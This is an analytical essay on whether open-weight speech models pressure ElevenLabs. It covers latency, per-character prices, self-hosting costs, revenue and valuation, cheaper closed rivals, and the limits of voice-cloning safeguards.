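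Two of ElevenLabs' own voice agents, which combine speech recognition, a language model and TTS, take about three times as long as a human to start replying. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) reports results from Artificial Analysis in which Eleven Realtime v1 Max started speaking after 0.57 seconds on average and v1 Mini after 0.62. ElevenLabs presents these times as the shortest in the comparison.

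If TTS accounts for 150 of v1 Max's 570 milliseconds, the other steps take 420. With those steps unchanged, a TTS model that took 75 milliseconds would bring the total to 495, and one that took 440 would bring it to 860. A caller would probably notice the increase to 860, but nobody would notice the four-millisecond difference between Alibaba's two models. A developer with a slow language model would save more time by replacing the language model first.

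Opening a new connection for every reply also adds delay, about 44 milliseconds in Gradium's tests from Paris. Coval's results exclude this delay for every provider. Gradium's *Time to First Audio* describes how to avoid it by opening one connection when the agent starts and using it for the whole call.

Consistency can matter as much as the median. The medians for v3 Conversational and Deepgram's Aura-2 were similar, at 320 and 290 milliseconds, but one request in 20 took more than 522 milliseconds on Aura-2, compared with 393 on v3 Conversational. In a call with 20 replies, an Aura-2 agent would typically pause that long once, and the caller might start speaking just as the agent does.

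A company that runs an open-weight model beside its own telephone system can avoid most of the network delay, but it has to manage the queue of requests itself. By Alibaba's figures, handling six requests at once instead of one adds 232 milliseconds to the 1.7B model's response time, more than the longest internet round trip in ElevenLabs' guide. To stay ahead, the company would need enough processors for its busiest minutes.

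## How much pressure open weights put on ElevenLabs

A company that can run a good speech model on its own machines will pay ElevenLabs at most about c + s + q per million characters, where c is the cost of computing, s is the cost of the staff and spare machines that keep the service running, and q is the extra it would pay for ElevenLabs' voices and features. If c and s are small, ElevenLabs can charge little more than q. A permissive licence adds to the pressure because other companies can host the same model and compete on price, so even a customer without engineers can buy speech at close to cost.

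Open weights also let a customer keep its text and audio on its own network, and let its engineers retrain or repair the model, as Argmax did with Qwen3-TTS. In *ElevenLabs IPO preparations could start in 2028, says its CEO*, Dina (2026) names two competitors of ElevenLabs, Alibaba's open-source Qwen and Fish Audio. Both have published weights.

The argument that open weights put pressure on ElevenLabs is much stronger for Qwen3-TTS than for Voxtral TTS. Alibaba's licence allows commercial use, while Mistral's requires a separate deal. Without one, no other company can undercut Mistral by selling access to Voxtral, so the published weights do little to lower the price of Mistral's own service.

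### What ElevenLabs charges

In June 2026, ElevenLabs charged $100 per million characters for Multilingual v2 and v3, and $50 for its Flash models, according to Puter's *ElevenLabs API Pricing* (2026). The prices were the same in August. ElevenLabs then launched v4 at $22 and v4 Turbo at $11, but those prices lasted only two weeks. By mid-November, ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* listed v4 at $80 and Turbo at $40. ElevenLabs had also cut the prices of its older models by 20%, to $80 for Multilingual v2 and v3 and $40 for Flash.

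| Model | Price per million characters | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven v3 | $100 | August 2026 |
| Eleven v3 | $80 | November 2026 |
| Eleven v4 | $22 | First two weeks |
| Eleven v4 | $80 | November 2026 |
| Eleven v4 Turbo | $11 | First two weeks |
| Eleven v4 Turbo | $40 | November 2026 |
| Voxtral TTS, Mistral's API | $16 | August 2026 |
| Simba 3.2 | $10 | August 2026 |

ElevenLabs may have chosen its launch price for the link to the number 11, although the price also looks like a response to rivals charging $10 to $20. *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company habitually sets its valuations in multiples of 11, in reference to its name. Its Creator subscription also costs $22 a month, with the first month at $11. ElevenLabs almost quadrupled the launch price when the offer ended, so it evidently expected enough customers to pay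 far more than Mistral or Speechify charged.

The published plans give no volume discount. The $22 plan includes 275,000 characters of v4 and the $990 plan includes 12.375 million, so both cost $80 per million characters. Larger customers negotiate their prices. When ElevenLabs halved the price of its older Turbo models, its *We've reduced our costs, and we're sharing the savings with you* put the price for enterprise customers with very high volumes at as little as $15 per million. Resellers can charge much more. In mid-2026, LiveKit charged $150 per million for Flash v2.5 on its smaller plans and $60 on its Scale plan. The price of ElevenLabs' fast models has therefore varied about tenfold, depending on the buyer and the seller, and the customers most able to host a model themselves also get the lowest prices.

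### What it costs to run a model

Mistral's test of Voxtral TTS gives a starting point for c. With 32 requests at once, one Nvidia H200 processor converted 1,431 characters per second to speech, or about 5.15 million per hour. Rental prices vary by provider and contract length. At an assumed $4 an hour, the computing costs 4 / 5.15 = $0.78 per million characters if the processor is always busy. At 5% use, it processes 258,000 characters an hour for the same rent, and the cost rises to $15.53 per million, almost exactly what Mistral charged for its hosted version.

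To beat v4's current price, the company needs to generate more than 4 / 80 = 0.05 million characters an hour, which is only about 1% of what the processor can do. But a commercial user can't do this legally without a deal with Mistral, whose fee would add to the cost.

Qwen3-TTS carries no such fee, but the published figures suggest it produces much less speech per machine. With six requests at once, Alibaba's 1.7B model took 0.463 seconds to generate each second of audio for each request, so the machine produced about 13 seconds of speech per second. At 1,000 characters per minute, the rate ElevenLabs uses in its price list, that comes to about 780,000 characters an hour. Alibaba doesn't identify the machine or report results above six requests, so a well-tuned server might do considerably better. The table assumes $4 an hour for both.

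| | Voxtral TTS | Qwen3-TTS 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per hour at full use | 5.15 million | 0.78 million |
| Computing cost per million, full use | $0.78 | $5.14 |
| Computing cost per million, 5% use | $15.53 | $103 |
| Use needed to beat v4 at $80 | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Use needed to beat v4 Turbo at $40 | 1.9% | 12.9% |
| Use needed to beat Simba 3.2 at $10 | 7.8% | 51% |

These costs rise and fall in proportion to the rent. At $2 an hour, every cost and every threshold would be half as high.

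High use is hard to achieve in telephone services. A call centre that opens ten hours a day on weekdays is closed for 70% of the week, and during opening hours it needs spare capacity for its busiest minutes. The Voxtral figure also depends on handling 32 requests at once. Running 16 would shorten the wait for the first audio but, by Mistral's speed figures, cut output by about a third.

Staff and spare machines raise the threshold further. Suppose a company rents two servers all month, so that one can take over if the other fails, and an engineer who costs $200,000 a year spends a quarter of their time on them. The servers cost $5,840 a month and the engineer's time about $4,170, or roughly $10,000 in total. Hosting then costs less than v4 only above 125 million characters a month, or about 2,100 hours of speech. The threshold is 250 million characters for Turbo and a billion for Simba 3.2.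 Two servers running Qwen3-TTS nonstop at the rate above could produce only about 1.1 billion characters a month, so in practice this company would never save money by replacing Simba.

Audiobooks seem better suited to open models, because a publisher can rent a processor by the hour and keep it busy, but generating the speech is a small part of the cost of making one. At Mistral's rate, a 500,000-character novel takes less than six minutes and costs about 39 cents, compared with $40 on v4. An editor paid $30 an hour needs more than eight hours to listen to the whole recording, which costs about $250. If the open model's mistakes add 80 minutes of checking and repairs, they cancel the $40 saving. Qwen3-TTS often skips or invents words on long texts, so a publisher would need an automatic way to catch these errors before the low computing cost mattered much.

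For a small customer, s is far larger than c. Open weights put real pressure on the price ElevenLabs can charge a company that has engineers and converts several hundred million characters to speech a month, and such a company has probably already negotiated a discount.

### Privacy and adaptation

A hospital or bank may want to run its own model, even at a higher cost, to avoid sending callers' words to an outside supplier. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, reports in its profile *ElevenLabs* that besides private cloud deployments, the company offers versions that run on a customer's own premises or offline on a device such as a car or a wearable. A customer can therefore keep audio in-house without using open weights, though it still depends on ElevenLabs' contract and price.

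ElevenLabs will find it harder to match how far customers can adapt an open-weights model, because even with the fine-tuning it has promised, they won't be able to inspect or alter how its model works. Few customers have staff who could do that. Those that do include software companies that build speech into their products, which may be the customers ElevenLabs is most likely to lose to Qwen3-TTS.

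Open weights also protect customers when a supplier retires a model. Mistral has deprecated Voxtral TTS, but existing copies still work. When a provider retires a closed model, every customer has to move, and a publisher partway through a series of audiobooks may have to change the narrator's voice. That risk might justify keeping an open model as a backup, which would cost ElevenLabs little revenue but could give the customer more leverage when negotiating a renewal.

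### Cheap closed rivals

Nine models ranked above Eleven v3 on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for stock voices in August. All nine were closed and cost less than v3's $100, with a median price of $26.

| Model | Weights | Score | Price per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simba 3.2 | Closed | 1,229 | $10.00 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | Closed | 1,227 | $27.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Closed | 1,212 | $18.30 |
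| Sonic 3.5 | Closed | 1,202 | $49.00 |
| Realtime TTS 1.5 Max | Closed | 1,196 | $26.00 |
| Eleven v3 | Closed | 1,173 | $100.00 |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | Open | 1,123 | $15.00 |
| Voxtral TTS | Open | 1,070 | $16.00 |
| Kokoro | Open | 1,055 | $0.65 |

Customers leaving v3 could have switched to Simba 3.2, which cost a tenth as much, had a voice that listeners preferred, and required no new staff. The hosted versions of Voxtral and Fish Audio S2 Pro cost more than Simba and scored lower. In September, shortly before ElevenLabs released v4, Alibaba cut the prices of its hosted speech models by up to 95%. Alibaba had published the Qwen3-TTS weights in January, and ElevenLabs was still charging $100 in August, so these rivals explain a price cut between August and November better than the weights do.

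Kokoro is the exception among the open models. It cost less than a hundredth of what v3 did, yet by the arena's scores, listeners would choose it over v3 about a third of the time. ElevenLabs could earn very little by competing with a price of 65 cents for announcements or simple alerts that need only a plain reading. But cheap, plain speech is not new. In August, the oldest voices from Google and Amazon cost $4 per million characters, and ElevenLabs built its business by selling to customers who wanted something better.

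Open weights could still have an indirect effect. Speechify or Inworld may keep prices low partly because their customers could otherwise run Qwen3-TTS, and some hosted services may use models built on published ones. Price lists can't distinguish this effect from ordinary competition between closed services. Prices may also be low simply because speech has become cheaper to generate, which is the reason ElevenLabs gave for its earlier price cut to Turbo.

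Sacra's account of the competition supports the emphasis on closed rivals. It covers large technology companies, specialist voice companies, music generators and dubbing studios, but has no category for open-weight speech models. It also puts ElevenLabs' price per minute at five times Cartesia's. That ratio is too high for the fast models. In August, ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 cost $50 and Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 cost $49. At LiveKit, Flash cost three times as much as Sonic 3 on the smaller plans and 1.6 times as much on the Scale plan.

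### Revenue, valuation and agents

ElevenLabs' revenue appears to have grown in 2026, which suggests that free models weren't taking much of its business. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue, the current rate of sales projected over a year, rose from $330 million at the end of 2025 to about $450 million in March 2026 and $700 million in November. Stanciuc also reports $700 million in recurring revenue, citing one person who spoke to Bloomberg. The two figures may have a common source. ElevenLabs declined to comment.

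The growth may have slowed. Sacra dates the $600 million mark to June, and Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*, reported in July that Staniszewski did not dispute an interviewer's figure of nearly $600 million. If those dates are right, the company added about $45 million of annualised revenue per month in the first half of the year and $20 million per month from June to November. But the company gave its figure as $600 million in September. If it only passed that mark then, the later pace was about $50 million per month. The public numbers are therefore consistent with either a marked slowdown or none, and any slowdown could have been caused by free models, cheap closed ones or something else.

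Investors don't seem worried. In September, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that a $300 million sale of employees' shares had valued the company at $22 billion, double its valuation in February. By late November it was in early talks to raise money at $33 billion. That is 47 times its annual revenue, whereas Synthesia, a London AI video company, was worth about 29 times its revenue in January. But investors can be wrong, and Stanciuc suggests that the large gains early investors made from Anthropic's stock market listing may be encouraging them to pay more.

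Investors in ElevenLabs are increasingly buying a voice-agent business. The company says enterprise customers now provide 55% of its revenue, and that recurring revenue from ElevenAgents more than tripled between February and September. Its agents hold over 15 million conversations a week. Klarna began using one for first-line phone support for its 35 million US customers in February, according to Sacra, and Revolut uses them for more than four million customers in over 30 languages.

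ElevenLabs didn't disclose how large its agent business was before it tripled, so it's unclear how much of the company's growth came from agents. Total annualised revenue was probably around $400 million in February, which means it had grown by about $200 million by September. If agent revenue rose from $40 million to $120 million, it accounts for 40% of that growth. If it rose from $100 million to $300 million, it accounts for all of it, and revenue from everything else was flat. The second case would support the argument that open weights put pressure on ElevenLabs, because the company could be losing ground in plain speech while its total revenue grew.

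Agents are better protected because speech generation is only part of what customers pay for. Speech Engine, which adds listening and speaking to a customer's own chatbot, is listed at 8 cents per minute of conversation. If the agent talks for half of the call, Turbo alone would cost 2 cents per minute, and live speech recognition would add less than half a cent. The remaining 5.6 cents, approximately, pays for the software that connects the parts. A free speech model would therefore save at most 2 of the 8 cents, and only for a customer willing to assemble the rest.

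### What the companies and their backers say

Staniszewski accepts the premise of the argument for pressure, which is that voice models will become a commodity. Sultanli (2025), in *ElevenLabs CEO*, reports that he told the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October 2025 that this would happen within a few years, with little difference in quality between suppliers, but that the best model is still a major advantage in the short term. TechCrunch's *ElevenLabs just hit $6.6B* describes the company's turn towards agents as its plan for that future. Alibaba's release of Qwen3-TTS fits his forecast, but it came three months after the conference, so it can't have caused the change of direction.

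Sequoia Capital's *ElevenLabs' Mati Staniszewski* argues that combining models with a full product makes it harder for customers to leave and for rivals with only a model to compete. It also argues that carefully labelled recordings are an easier advantage to defend than the network's design. Sequoia led ElevenLabs' funding round in February and profits if others believe this. The second point does have some support, since Alibaba and Mistral both published detailed accounts of their architectures but said very little about where their recordings came from.

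Mistral's actions suggest limits on how hard it wants to compete through open weights. It withheld Voxtral's cloning encoder, restricted the model's commercial use and made its successor closed. If Mistral had expected open weights to win customers from ElevenLabs, it would probably have given businesses a version they could use.

The effect of open weights is hardest to measure among customers, because the ones ElevenLabs names chose to stay or join, and a firm that moves its speech to Qwen3-TTS has little reason to announce it. Qwen3-TTS's high download count shows plenty of interest, but many of its users might never have paid for speech anyway.

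The products ElevenLabs announced in New York in November would make it harder for customers to leave. Memory will keep a record of what each returning caller has said, such as a preference for Spanish or a planned house move. Murphy notes that the customer database remains the main record, but Memory holds details that have no field there. Routines will handle tasks around a call, such as screening a mortgage applicant beforehand or offering a cancelled appointment to someone on a waiting list. A company that replaced ElevenAgents would have to rebuild these processes and move the stored details, but one that only buys speech can switch suppliers by changing a small part of its software. The Partner Program and Marketplace, also announced that day, are meant to expand ElevenLabs' business with large customers.

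Murphy presents all this as an effort to make conversations with AI feel natural and does not mention Qwen or Voxtral. The effort is also a sensible response to cheap speech generation from any source. ElevenLabs even benefits from open weights here, since it plans to help customers fine-tune open-source language models for their agents.

ElevenLabs' plain speech business remains more exposed. Stripe reports that the company has adopted usage-based billing for new pay-as-you-go plans, which let customers start without a commitment and leave easily. Distribution deals offer some protection. In May, Spotify announced that it would let authors produce audiobooks with ElevenLabs directly through its service, and an author who does so doesn't need to compare models.

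### Controls on voice cloning

A hosted service can intervene at several points when someone tries to clone a voice. It can require proof of consent before creating the clone, as Google does by asking for a recording of the speaker agreeing. It can refuse suspicious text, mark the audio it generates and record which account requested it. If a victim complains, the provider can delete the clone and close the account.

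Google puts its SynthID watermark on all audio from its models, according to Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue*. TechCrunch lists watermarking, detection of AI-generated audio and device authentication among ElevenLabs' measures against deepfakes. ElevenLabs also sells a product that listens to a live call and estimates whether the caller is human. Its intended users include government agencies.

Alibaba can do none of this for a copy of Qwen3-TTS on someone else's computer. It doesn't see the recordings or the text and can't delete a clone. If it released a safer version, the old one would still work. Users can remove any check in the accompanying software. The licence offers little help, because fraudsters are unlikely to respect its terms. The missing encoder in Voxtral TTS is a more effective barrier.

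There is little public evidence on how well the hosted checks work. Sacra reports that people have used ElevenLabs' technology to make controversial deepfakes, and that US senators have asked the company for details of its controls against scams. Past failures show that the checks can be beaten, but outsiders cannot calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts the checks blocked. A proper test would try to clone many voices without permission and count how many attempts succeeded, as well as how many legitimate users the service turned away.

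An impostor might use an open model to fake a consent recording. Baroudi and colleagues found that an older detector flagged genuine recordings about as often as Qwen3-TTS's clones, so a provider relying on similar software could miss the forgery. Asking the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence would stop someone from reusing an old recording, but not someone who can generate any sentence in the victim's voice.

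A SynthID watermark is good evidence that speech came from Google's models, but a clip without one could be a real recording or the output of any other system. A bank that checked only for watermarks would miss everyone using downloaded weights and catch only careless users of hosted services.

Detecting synthetic speech directly avoids that problem but creates false alarms. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of them from cloned voices, and its detector is right 99% of the time for both cloned and genuine voices. It catches 99 of the clones but also flags about 10,000 genuine customers, so only about one alert in a hundred is correct. The bank could respond to an alert by asking another security question, but not by refusing the call. Staniszewski predicts that within three to five years people in business will assume they are talking to AI. If he is right, many synthetic callers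 will be legitimate assistants, and the bank will need to know whom they represent.
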